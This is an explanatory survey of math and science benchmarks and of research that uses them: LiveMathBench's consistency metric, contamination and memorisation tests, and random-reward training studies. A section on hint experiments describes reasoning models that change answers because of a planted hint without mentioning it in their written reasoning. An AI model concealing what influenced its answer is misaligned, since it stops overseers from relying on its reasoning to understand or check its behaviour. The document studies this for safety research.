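The measure can distinguish models with the same average accuracy. A model that always solves three-quarters of the questions and never solves the rest averages 75%, as does a model with a 75% chance on every question. With *k* = 16 and τ = 1, the first still scores 75%, but the second scores 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%. At τ = 0.5, the second scores about 99%, because it almost always gets at least half of its attempts right. A user who asked it each question 16 times and took the most common answer would nearly always be right. The threshold that matters depends on whether the user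 will ask once or many times.

Liu and colleagues used *k* = 16 and recommend at least three times as many attempts as *k*, because the estimate fluctuates with fewer. They therefore collected 48 attempts per problem, or 11,424 answers per model.

Requiring 16 correct answers out of 16 also magnifies marking errors. If the judge wrongly rejected 4% of correct answers at random, a perfect model would be marked correct all 16 times on only 0.96¹⁶ = 52% of questions. The best LiveMathBench result at that threshold is 69.5%, so random rejections can't have been that common for that model. Some of the 4% disagreement was presumably wrong acceptances, and some probably came from the judge repeatedly mismarking answers to the same awkward questions.

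### What the first results showed

The scores below come from the paper's later version, which includes models from early 2025. These models are all old now, so the scores are of historical interest.

| Model | Greedy accuracy | At least 1 of 16 right | At least 8 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.0% | 53.3% | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 | 41.6% | 47.3% | 39.4% | 32.9% |
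| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 70.8% | 41.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.7% | 69.6% | 47.3% | 29.0% |
| o1-mini | 74.1% | 89.5% | 76.3% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 91.8% | 83.6% | 69.5% |
| o3-mini | 84.7% | 94.3% | 85.7% | 65.3% |

DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, lost the smallest share of its score when all 16 attempts had to be right. It fell from 81.1% to 69.5%, a loss of about one-seventh, while GPT-4o lost half of its score and Llama-3.1-8B four-fifths. o3-mini led on ordinary accuracy and R1 led on the all-correct score, but both leads are only about four points, too small to rank two models on 119 problems.

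The paper states that the models' performance falls even when only half the attempts must be right. Its table generally shows this for the ordinary chat models, but o1-mini, R1 and o3-mini all score higher at that threshold than on greedy accuracy. Their scores drop notably only when nearly all attempts must be right.

Mistral's row shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate. It solved 41.6% of the questions with greedy decoding and only 47.3% at least once in 16 tries, so its attempts must have been very similar. GPT-4o did better on a single attempt and solved far more questions at least once, but Mistral's all-correct score was more than ten points higher. A model that gave the same answer every time would keep the same score as the threshold rose, however many answers were wrong. G-Pass@*k* therefore depends on how much randomness the tester allows. Liu and colleagues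 varied the sampling settings and found most models stable across the common ones, though the Qwen2.5-Math models got much worse at high randomness.

The token limit may also have hurt the closed models. The evaluation capped them at 8,192 tokens per answer to save money, while open reasoning models could write up to 32,768. Some of o1-mini's and o3-mini's failures may be long solutions cut off at the limit, which would lower their all-correct scores.

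### The entrance exam and the Putnam

The paper compares nine models on the easiest-sounding and hardest-sounding parts of the benchmark. Their greedy accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 86.4% on the mock entrance exams and from 9.1% to 36.4% on the Putnam problems, so the best model on the Putnam did worse than the weakest on the exams. With only 11 Putnam problems, each is worth 9.1 percentage points and the standard error is around 13 points, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain.

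| Model | Exams, greedy | Exams, all 16 | Putnam, at least once | Putnam, greedy | Putnam, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 41.8% | 29.9% | 18.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.2% | 53.1% | 60.0% | 36.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 77.3% | 53.8% | 47.0% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 86.4% | 55.0% | 88.4% | 27.3% | 11.7% |

QwQ had the strangest results. It solved almost every Putnam problem at least once in 16 attempts, but only three of the 11 with greedy decoding, and its all-correct score was 11.7%. Liu and colleagues conjecture that models learn superficial patterns from their training data, which raise Pass@*k* without improving real reasoning. A simpler explanation that would produce the same results is that hard problems need more steps, which leaves more chances for error. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step solution succeeds 90%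 of the time and a hundred-step solution 37%.

Marking only the final answer may also inflate the figures in the "at least once" column. In one of the Putnam problems, the solver draws *n* random numbers between 0 and 1 and must find the expected length of the longest zigzag (a sequence that alternately rises and falls) that can be picked out of them in order. For *n* = 2 the length is always 2. For *n* = 3, four of the six possible orders are zigzags and the longest zigzag in the other two has length 2, so the average is 8/3. A straight line through those two values gives (2*n* + 2)/3, which is the right answer. Putnam graders want a proof and would give little credit for the formula alone, but LiveMathBench gives it full marks.

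Reasoning models lost less than chat models at the strict threshold, and the paper attributes this to self-correction. One LiveMathBench problem defines a sequence that starts at 1, in which term *n* + 1 is 10^*n* times the square of term *n*. The first four terms are powers of ten with exponents 0, 1, 4 and 11. The chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct calculated these correctly, guessed the formula (2^*n* − *n* − 2)/3 for the exponent, and "verified" it by writing that −1/3 equals 0. The reasoning model QwQ first calculated the fourth exponent as 12. Its formula, 2^*n* − *n* − 1, gave 11, so it redid the sum and found its error.

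QwQ also writes much longer answers, so the team tested whether length alone explained the difference. In one test, they had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solve each problem several times and took a vote among its answers. In another, the model solved the problem repeatedly within one long answer, with a line between attempts telling it to re-evaluate. Both methods helped a little, but voting still scored well below QwQ even with the same total amount of text.

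### Scores of newer models

*Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, April 2026) reported scores on each part of the benchmark. It tested a method for letting AI agents share notes, using a model working alone as the baseline. The table shows the baseline scores for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and for a small open model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers.

| Part | Questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
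|---|---|---|---|
| Mock entrance exams | 44 | 84.1% | 86.4% |
| AMC | 46 | 67.4% | 93.5% |
| Chinese olympiad | 18 | 72.2% | 88.9% |
| Putnam | 11 | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Hard split, December 2024 | 21 | 52.4% | 76.2% |
| May 2025 edition | 100 | 36.0% | 69.0% |

The question counts for the hard split and the May edition are inferred from the percentages, which fit totals of 21 (the English questions) and 100 (the full set). Gemini 3 Pro solved 105 of the 119 December problems, or 88%. It gained most on the Putnam, solving eight of 11 problems against three for QwQ. The Putnam was also the part that separated models best in 2024. The olympiad problems were easier than their name suggests, since even the small model solved 13 of the 18.

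Scores on the mock exams have barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro solved 38 of the 44 problems, the same as QwQ's greedy result from 2024, and the small model solved 37. Three models of such different strength probably would not score nearly the same if the remaining problems were just hard high-school mathematics. Faulty reference answers, missing figures or a strict judge would all produce that plateau. When Yao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the notes that the agents had written on their first attempts, it solved 40, so at most four problems can be impossible to get right. Someone would have to read the missed questions to find the cause.

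Models released since then almost certainly have little room left to improve on the December edition. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs, lists results the MathArena project had published by September 18, 2026. In those results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on that year's AIME, the invitational exam for the best AMC entrants.

### Leaking the test on purpose

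Liu and colleagues also deliberately contaminated a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 200,000 worked problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, mixed with 0, 6, 8, 10 or 16 rounds of leaked test data. For each of the five versions, they compared greedy accuracy with the share of questions the model solved on all 16 attempts.

| Rounds of leaked test data | Gap between greedy accuracy and the all-correct score |
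|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points |
| 6 | 22 points |
| 8 | 20 points |
| 10 | 18 points |
| 16 | 26 points |

Leakage raised greedy accuracy, but the all-correct score did not rise as much. The gap between the two was 5 points in the clean model and at least 18 in every contaminated one.

A model may fail to repeat a leaked answer consistently, probably because it has only partly learned it. Suppose the leak raises the chance of a right answer to a question from 20% to 60%. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it will now usually give the right answer, which adds a full question to the model's score. With random sampling, the chance of 16 right answers in a row is only 0.6¹⁶, about 0.03%, so the all-correct score barely changes. This explanation fits Singh's experiment with invented facts, where 32 repetitions of every record raised accuracy by no more than 10.7 points.

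The all-correct score therefore resists inflation better than greedy accuracy does when a small model has only partly memorized the test. But a strict threshold doesn't necessarily protect a benchmark in general, because a model that had thoroughly memorized the answers would get all 16 attempts right. A large model trained on many copies of the answer key could well do this.

The experiment also doesn't provide a test for contamination, because the paper's main results include models that nobody contaminated on purpose, with gaps just as wide. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the official chat version of the same small model, has a gap of 21 points, o1-mini has 26 and QwQ has 33. Unless all three had seen the questions, a capable but erratic model can have a gap of around 20 points without contamination. The gap also depends on the starting score, since a model with 24% accuracy can't lose more than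 24 points.

The design also has weaknesses. The gap did not grow steadily with the amount of leaked data, shrinking from 22 to 18 between 6 and 10 rounds before reaching 26. The team used one small model and contaminated it during fine-tuning, whereas real leaks often happen in pretraining, where a question is one document among billions. The team also did not train a control model on the same number of repeats of unrelated problems, so some of the lost stability could come from training on any repetitive data.

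### How live the benchmark has been

The paper promises ongoing updates, as does OpenCompass' *GPassK* (2024), the code page from the laboratory's model-testing project. The page's news list records the paper in December 2024, the public release of the questions in January 2025 along with fixes for "potential errors", and a second edition in June 2025. By April 2026 the list had nothing newer. OpenCompass' *LiveMathBench*, the page where researchers download the questions, describes the same two editions. The benchmark was updated for about six months and has since consisted of two fixed sets of questions.

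The second edition, dated May 2025, has 100 problems from various countries, some of them not in English. Because its sources are different, it is hard to compare with the first. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% on the December problems and 69% on the May ones, which could mean that some of the older problems were in its training data, but the small model's score fell even further, from 71% to 36%. The May problems are probably harder, but the two editions share no questions that would let a researcher separate the effect of difficulty from that of freshness.

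It is also doubtful that all the questions were new to the models in December 2024. Liu and colleagues describe their sources as the latest exams and say the problems overlap little with public datasets, but they don't measure the overlap. The zigzag problem comes from the December 2023 Putnam, so its solution had been online for a year when the benchmark came out, and models trained during 2024 could have been trained on it. If they were, it helped little, since none of the nine models compared solved more than four of the 11 Putnam problems with greedy decoding.

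The mock exams are a harder case, because their questions can be newly written but still test familiar techniques. Mock papers drill the techniques that the real exam rewards, so a new question is often an old one with different numbers. One LiveMathBench question asks for the smallest value of (*x*³e^(3*x*) − 3 ln *x* − 1)/*x* for positive *x*. The solution is to write *x*³e^(3*x*) as e^(3*x* + 3 ln *x*) and use the inequality e^*t* ≥ *t* + 1. The numerator is then at least 3*x*, and the answer is 3. A model that has worked through a few exercises of this type can use the same method even if it hasn't seen this question. That may partly explain why chat models that solved only one or two Putnam problems got more than half of the mock exam right.

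Of these problems, only the May 2025 edition has been directly tested for memorisation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question, and none could complete the rest word for word. But those models were all older than the questions, whereas Gemini 3 Pro came out about five months after OpenCompass put the May problems online and about ten months after the December ones.

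## Experiments that use GPQA and LiveMathBench as reference domains

Researchers also use benchmarks in experiments that don't rank models. The benchmark then serves as a reference domain, a set of questions with a known property that the experiment relies on. LiveMathBench, whose problems come from recent exams, can serve as a clean control. A model that finished training before the problems appeared cannot have memorised them, so if it does something only on older tests, memorisation is a likely reason. GPQA, whose science questions were written by specialists to be hard to answer by web search, can serve as a hard setting, in which a model usually has to work out the answer and often gets it wrong.

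### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

The best-known use of LiveMathBench as a control followed an unexpected result about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to make models better at mathematics. In this method, the model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a program compares each one with the reference answer, giving a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The training algorithm then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

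In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random instead of using the program. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model from Alibaba, still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems, even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. It gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 24.1 with rewards for only wrong answers. Random rewards had little effect on the Llama and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse.

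The result matters because open research on this kind of training relies heavily on Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 46 studies that trained a model this way, and 44 used a Qwen model.

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for why random rewards help Qwen2.5 on MATH-500. The model might have seen MATH-500 during pretraining, so that any training helps it recall memorised answers. Or it might be so good at mathematics that even noisy training helps. If the second explanation were right, random rewards should also help on problems Qwen2.5 has never seen.

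### Finishing a question from its first words

To look for memorised questions, Wu and colleagues cut each problem short and asked the model to continue the text. One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given the first 40% of the text, which stops before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, continued with a different question about divisors.

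The table shows how often the models, given the first 60% of each problem, reproduced the rest exactly. The last two columns show how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer when given the whole problem and when given the shortened one.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes | Llama 3.1 8B completes | Qwen right, whole problem | Qwen right, first 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% |
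| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% | 53.0% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 7.0% | 2.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised a large part of MATH-500. It completed 273 of the 500 problems exactly, while Llama completed 19. Qwen's overall score was 72.2%, so if it answered all 273 of those problems correctly, it solved only 39% of the others.

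The two AIME rows are stronger evidence than the LiveMathBench row. On AIME 2024, the model got four of the 30 problems right whether it saw the whole text or only 40% of it. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, it got five right from the whole text and none from the first 60%. Thirty problems is a small sample, but both sets come from the same exam, a year apart, so a difference in subject or style can't explain the contrast.

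The base version of Llama is a poor comparison for Qwen's accuracy. Wu and colleagues contrast Qwen's 53.6% on shortened MATH-500 problems with Llama's 2.4%, but that Llama is a base model without chat training and got only 1.6% right on the whole problems. The chat version scored 43.6% on whole problems and 15.0% on shortened ones. Removing 40% of the text therefore left it with about a third of its score, while Qwen kept about three-quarters. The chat version's 15.0% may come from lucky guesses, since some MATH-500 answers are small whole numbers, or some of the problems may have been in Llama's training data too.

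### How much the control can prove

Qwen2.5 is older than the May 2025 problems, so the zero on LiveMathBench is mainly useful as a check on the method. It shows that the completion test doesn't give false positives on problems a model can't have seen, provided the test withholds enough of each problem. When the models saw 80% of each LiveMathBench problem, both Qwen and Llama completed five of the 100 exactly, presumably because the last few words of an exam question are often predictable.

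One hundred problems are enough to distinguish zero from 54.6%, but not to reliably detect a small memorised share. If a model had memorised 3% of such problems, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in twenty, so the zero can't rule out a share of up to about 3%. A share that small could still account for nearly three of Qwen's seven points on the same problems.

Exact completion also misses subtler leaks. Before Wu and colleagues ran their test, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the random-reward study, described one in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Qwen2.5-Math kept its accuracy when researchers changed the numbers in well-known test questions, and Lambert suspected that Alibaba had trained it on questions with the same wording as the test but different numbers. Such a model could complete a test question with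 the wrong numbers and so pass the completion test. The 273 exact completions suggest that the leak of MATH-500 went further than Lambert guessed, but the kind of leak he described could still exist in tests where exact completion is near zero.

Wu and colleagues also computed ROUGE-L, a softer measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with gaps. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math scored 78 and Llama 41. On LiveMathBench they scored 33 and 32, which gives some reassurance that Qwen wasn't producing even near-copies. Neither measure would show whether a model had learned a solution technique from a similar exam.

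Qwen2.5 completed only one of the 272 problems in MinervaMath, although the benchmark dates from 2022, two years before the model. Age alone therefore doesn't decide whether a test is contaminated. How widely people have copied it probably matters more, and collections of competition problems with worked solutions are common on the web. Researchers who need a control can use a test newer than the model to rule out memorised questions, but they can't assume that an older test has leaked.

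The completion test has a more serious weakness with current models. Wu and colleagues ran it on the next generation, Qwen3, including both the base models and the versions Alibaba had trained further to chat and reason. The figures are for MATH-500, again using 60% of each problem.

| Qwen3 size | Base model completes | Finished model completes |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| 8B | 32.0% | 5.8% |
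| 14B | 43.6% | 7.4% |

Larger base models memorised more. The finished models look almost as clean as Llama, although Alibaba made them from the same base models. Further training seems to have taught them to respond to a piece of text instead of continuing it, which hides what they memorised but doesn't necessarily remove it. The finished 14B model still got 24.8% of the shortened problems right. Most developers of leading models release only the finished version, so a low completion rate for such a model is weak evidence that its training data was clean.

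### RandomCalculation

Finding that a model has memorised questions doesn't show that memorisation caused the gains from random rewards. To test this, Wu and colleagues needed to repeat the training on problems that no model could have seen. LiveMathBench was unsuitable because its hundred problems are too few to train on and give a standard error of 2.6 points at a score of 7%. So they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, and called the result RandomCalculation.

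The program randomly combines whole numbers between 0 and 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using the four basic operations. It produced 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. Training used 700 of the five-step problems or 700 of the ten-step ones, with the other 300 held back for testing.

The answers are awkward decimals such as 8586.00036544592, and a model would almost never get one exactly right. A reward of 1 or 0 would therefore be 0 nearly every time, with nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead. For a model's answer *a* and a true answer *b*,

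*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first penalty depends on the absolute error and the second on the relative error. An answer of 8586.5 to the problem above earns about 0.75. An answer of 8600 earns about 0.5, because it loses the whole first half but almost none of the second.

Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues attributed small improvements on five-step problems to the model learning the answer format, and these faded on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which reward wrong answers, made performance collapse quickly. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500,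 and that the results rule out mathematical strength as the explanation.

The second conclusion goes too far because the experiment changed several things at once. MATH-500 consists of word problems with short answers, while RandomCalculation consists of long arithmetic to many decimal places. A model could be strong enough at competition mathematics to benefit from noisy training there, but not at ten-step arithmetic. The correct reward was also graded, while the random one was still a coin toss. The experiment does show that random rewards do not improve Qwen at every kind of mathematics.

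### Rival explanations

Wu and colleagues' explanation of the mechanism largely matches the one in the random-reward study. The training algorithm, GRPO, limits how much one update can change each token's probability, typically to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it rising. A token at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. Training with random rewards therefore tends to make a model do more of what it already does. Wu and colleagues think that on MATH-500 this means reciting memorised answers.

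Shao and colleagues think the gains under random rewards come from a habit they call code reasoning, in which the model writes its solution as a Python program without running it. Code reasoning rose from 65% of answers to over 90% under random rewards. The closest they have come to a reply on contamination is the abstract of their February 2026 revision, which concedes that the gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements" but does not mention contamination.

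The paper's own figures suggest that the habit of using code explains only part of the gain. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. At those rates, the average score is 49.4% if 65% of answers use code and 57.6% if 90% do. Even if every answer used code, the score would be 60.9%, which accounts for 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained. The rest would have to come from better answers within each type.

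Learning to handle the chat format also accounts for most of the gain from training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that, before this training, the model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with the bare questions but only 50.6% with the official chat format. Training raised the score from the lower figure to close to the higher one.

In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues reported AIME results consistent with contamination. On AIME 2024, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models they trained, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

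Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that gains from random rewards depend on the probability limit or on contamination. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the limit took effect on at most 0.2% of tokens, and switching it off often improved the results. Without the limit, random rewards also raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek R1's answers from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. They take this as proof that the effect isn't confined to contaminated Qwen models. But they also say that both the original Llama model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so this is not a clean test without a control such as AIME 2025.

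*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against contamination as the sole explanation. It used freshly generated arithmetic problems to compare two snapshots of OLMo 2, an open model with published intermediate versions. One snapshot came from the end of pretraining and the other from soon afterwards, when the developers had started to add curated, task-focused data. The experiment trained both snapshots on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the answers came from the later snapshot, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9.

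When the answers came from the earlier snapshot, the later one improved from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but that run accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain over the 16 runs. The 13.7-point average is better evidence, and leaked questions cannot explain it. However, a new question can still be of a familiar type, and the later snapshot had just begun training on material chosen to help with tasks.

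The later paper *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (ICML 2026) traces the recall of memorised solutions under unreliable rewards to particular parts of the network. Layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall, and later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening certain components raised or lowered the part of the score that came from contamination. This is better evidence than a completion test because it changes the suspected cause and observes the effect. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

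Gupta and Joshi call the question open because the studies differ in prompts, settings and models. That seems right for the mechanism, but the practical lesson for choosing a benchmark is less contested. Gupta and Joshi recommend using questions newer than the model, testing more than one family of models, and checking for contamination. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends random rewards as a routine comparison, to see how much of a new method's gain requires no information from the reward.

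### Hints on easy and hard questions

Researchers choose GPQA for a different reason, its difficulty. Many experiments study the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model is more likely to depend on that reasoning when the question is hard, because it may be able to answer an easy question without it.

One group of experiments tests whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. Researchers add a hint to the question, such as a suggestion that a particular option is right, and find the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint. If the score is low, people can't rely on a model's reasoning to find out why it did something.

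Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models say when a hint has influenced their answers. They used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that is much easier than GPQA. DeepSeek R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The other reasoning models they tested also did much better than ordinary chat models.

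Anthropic's 2025 study put hints into both MMLU and GPQA questions. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same problem, the Anthropic study used six types of hint and tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Using the same hints on both benchmarks can show whether a result like R1's 59% holds on harder questions. Difficulty could change the result in either direction. A model that can't solve a question may rely on the hint more openly, or it may write a long justification for the hinted option without mentioning the hint. This matters for safety because people would most want to read a model's reasoning when they can't check the answer themselves.

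GPQA and MMLU differ in more than difficulty. GPQA's science questions often need long calculations, while MMLU covers many subjects, so a gap between the two could come from the subject or from the length of the reasoning. Comparing easy and hard questions within GPQA would separate these causes better, but the Diamond set has only 198 questions, so each group would be small.

### Detecting wrong answers from the reasoning

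Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, used GPQA Diamond to study programs that try to detect wrong answers from a model's reasoning. They suspected that many of these detectors rely mostly on the final answer, for instance by checking whether ten attempts at the same question agree. To test this, they replaced every final answer with the correct one while leaving the reasoning alone, and in a separate test they deleted the steps that announce an answer. A detector that relies on the reasoning should do about as well on the altered attempts as on the originals.

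The experiments tested eight detectors on four benchmarks and five models, with ten attempts per question. The benchmarks were GPQA, whose science questions resist simple retrieval; MATH-500; a puzzle test about keeping track of swapped objects; and a test of causal reasoning. The performance measure is AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

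The performance of several established detectors changed a lot under the two tests, which means that much of their apparent accuracy came from the final answers. The team's own simple detector held up in the most cases. It measures things like hedging words, self-directed questions, and how much the vocabulary of the ten attempts overlaps. It can't check whether a step is valid, so its success suggests that wrong reasoning often reads as hesitant or inconsistent.

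A model that reproduces a memorised solution gives tidy, confident reasoning whether or not it could have solved the problem, and the clearest evidence of memorised solutions is for MATH-500. None of the five models in this study was a Qwen model, but results on MATH-500 alone would still be hard to trust. GPQA is a useful second benchmark because tests with rewritten versions of its questions have not shown large gains from memorisation, at least for models from 2025.

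### Whether saturation spoils GPQA for this

Saturation is especially a problem for experiments that study wrong answers, because GPT-6 Astra gives only about seven on GPQA Diamond. Suppose a detector has a true AUC of 0.7 and rates one answer to each of the 198 questions. With 60 wrong answers, the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.04. With seven, it is about 0.11, which makes it hard to tell a mediocre detector from a good one. Worse, some of the seven may be questions with a faulty answer key, which would lower a detector's score for trusting sound reasoning.

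The models that Zollicoffer and colleagues tested, such as Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, are well behind the leading models, so their study doesn't have this problem. GPQA remains hard for many small and open models, whose internals academic researchers can most easily examine.

Hint experiments on the best models have a similar problem. A hint towards the right option can change the model's answer only on questions it would otherwise miss, again about seven. Researchers can put a hint towards a wrong option in every question, but a model that would otherwise answer correctly is unlikely to follow it, and the few cases in which it does may not be typical.

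A model may stop needing written reasoning for most GPQA questions before its score reaches the ceiling. Extended thinking added only about six points to Claude Opus 4.5's Diamond score, so on most questions the long reasoning did not affect whether its answer was correct. A researcher who wants questions that need written reasoning should run the model without it and keep only the questions the model gets wrong. For a strong model, that leaves a few dozen at best, so a harder benchmark would be a better choice.

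The oversight experiments that Rein's team built GPQA for are the least affected by improvements in models, because a better helper doesn't change which questions the judge can answer alone. The experiments also need a helper that is sometimes wrong, which a researcher can arrange by telling a strong model to argue for a wrong option.

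## MathArena: testing models on problems as they are published

MathArena, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT began in early 2025, is still adding questions, whereas LiveMathBench stopped after six months. At first MathArena took its problems from mathematics competitions. Within about a year the best models could solve nearly all of those, and the team switched to questions drawn from new research papers.

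### Running the models within days

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. When a competition ended, the team copied the problems, checked them by hand and ran the models a few hours to a few days later. Each model attempted every problem four times, and its score was the average. The team used each developer's recommended settings and did no tuning of its own, since that would have let the problems influence the result. The public leaderboard marked models released after the competition with a warning.

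A developer could in theory update a closed model with the new problems during those few days. Balunovic and colleagues consider this very unlikely because training on new data takes far longer.

A program compared final answers with the answer key. A second language model also judged each answer, and a person checked every case where the two disagreed. This care was necessary because the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

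Human experts graded the proofs. Competitions rarely publish their marking schemes, so the graders wrote their own, with points for partial progress. Two graders independently marked each anonymised solution. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), GPT-5 scored highest, with 16 of 42 points (38%), three points short of a bronze medal. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose one through a knockout tournament that it judged itself. A grader who looked at some of the raw proofs estimated that scores without this selection would have been below 10%.

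By the time of the paper, the team had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven sources, for about $2,000 in usage fees. GPT-5 led the four final-answer competitions with an average of 91.3%. But those competitions took place between February and May 2025 and GPT-5 came out in August, so MathArena marks its scores, and those of the other leaders, as possibly contaminated. A live benchmark guarantees a clean score only for models that already exist when the questions appear. One such model is o3-mini, which OpenAI released days before the AIME. It scored 86.7% there, against 84.4% for the top 1% of human contestants, and 67.5% on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), against 66.8% for the top 1%.

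### Ranking models on a few dozen problems

With so few problems, a small lead can easily be luck, so the team used a paired permutation test to decide which leads to trust. The test scores two models on each problem, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and adds up the differences to get the lead. If the models were equally good, it would not matter which answer came from which model. The test therefore swaps the two models' scores on each problem with a 50% chance and recalculates the lead. After many rounds, the share with a lead at least as big as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce a lead that large.

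Suppose model A solves eight of ten problems and model B solves five. Both solve four of them, A alone solves another four, B alone solves one, and neither solves the last. Swapping the models' results matters only on the five problems where they differ. Of the 32 equally likely ways to swap those five pairs, six (19%) give A a lead at least as large as its actual lead of three. A score of 80% against 50% is therefore weak evidence that A is better.

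To combine competitions of different lengths, the test divides each difference by the number of problems in its competition:

*T* = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) / *N*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the two models' results on one answer and *N*ᵢ is the number of problems in the competition it came from. Each competition then has equal weight.

Comparing a model with all the others in this way gives a range for its rank. If two of 12 models are significantly better than it and seven are significantly worse, it ranks somewhere from third to fifth. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 ranked between first and fourth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 77.3%, ranked between 12th and 17th.

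These ranges are probably too narrow for predicting who would win on next year's problems. The test treats four attempts at one problem as four separate pairs, although repeated attempts mostly give the same result. The error margins on the scores have the same flaw. The paper gives GPT-5's AIME score as 95.0% plus or minus 3.9 points, which assumes 120 independent answers. If only the 30 problems were counted as independent, the margin would be 7.8 points.

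### The same exam a year apart

Most of the competitions take place every year, so they can also be used to measure contamination. A model that had seen AIME 2024 in training should do unusually well on it compared with AIME 2025, although a gap could also arise because one year's exam was easier.

Balunovic and colleagues used human results to correct for differences in difficulty between the 2024 and 2025 exams. They paired the 2024 and 2025 scores at each percentile of human contestants and drew a line through the pairs. If the 2024 exam was easier, people at every percentile scored higher on it, which the line reflects. A model with no leaked questions in its training data should land near the line.

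Many models scored 10 to 20 points above it. By the formula for memorised answers, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would need to have memorised 20% to 40% of the exam to gain that much, and one with a true accuracy of 80% would need to have memorised 50% to 100%.

QwQ-32B-Preview was about 40 points above the line. It scored 33.3% on AIME 2025. If its true accuracy on the older exam was similar, it had memorised around 60% of that exam's problems, or 18 of 30. Partly memorised answers may also help explain its erratic results on the Putnam problems in LiveMathBench.

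On HMMT the gap between 2024 and 2025 was much smaller. The team attributes this to HMMT being less famous and so less likely to be in training datasets. HMMT is a useful control because it should have shown the same gap if models had improved at a different rate from people on every older competition.

The human line assumes that whatever made an exam easier for people made it easier for models by the same amount, which may not be true. An exam with more routine algebra and less geometry might suit models particularly well, and every model would score above the line because they were all tested on the same 30 problems. A single model's 10-point excess could also be noise. The result is more credible because a different method, the completion test by Wu and colleagues, also found memorised problems in AIME 2024 and none in AIME 2025.

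### New problems that were already online

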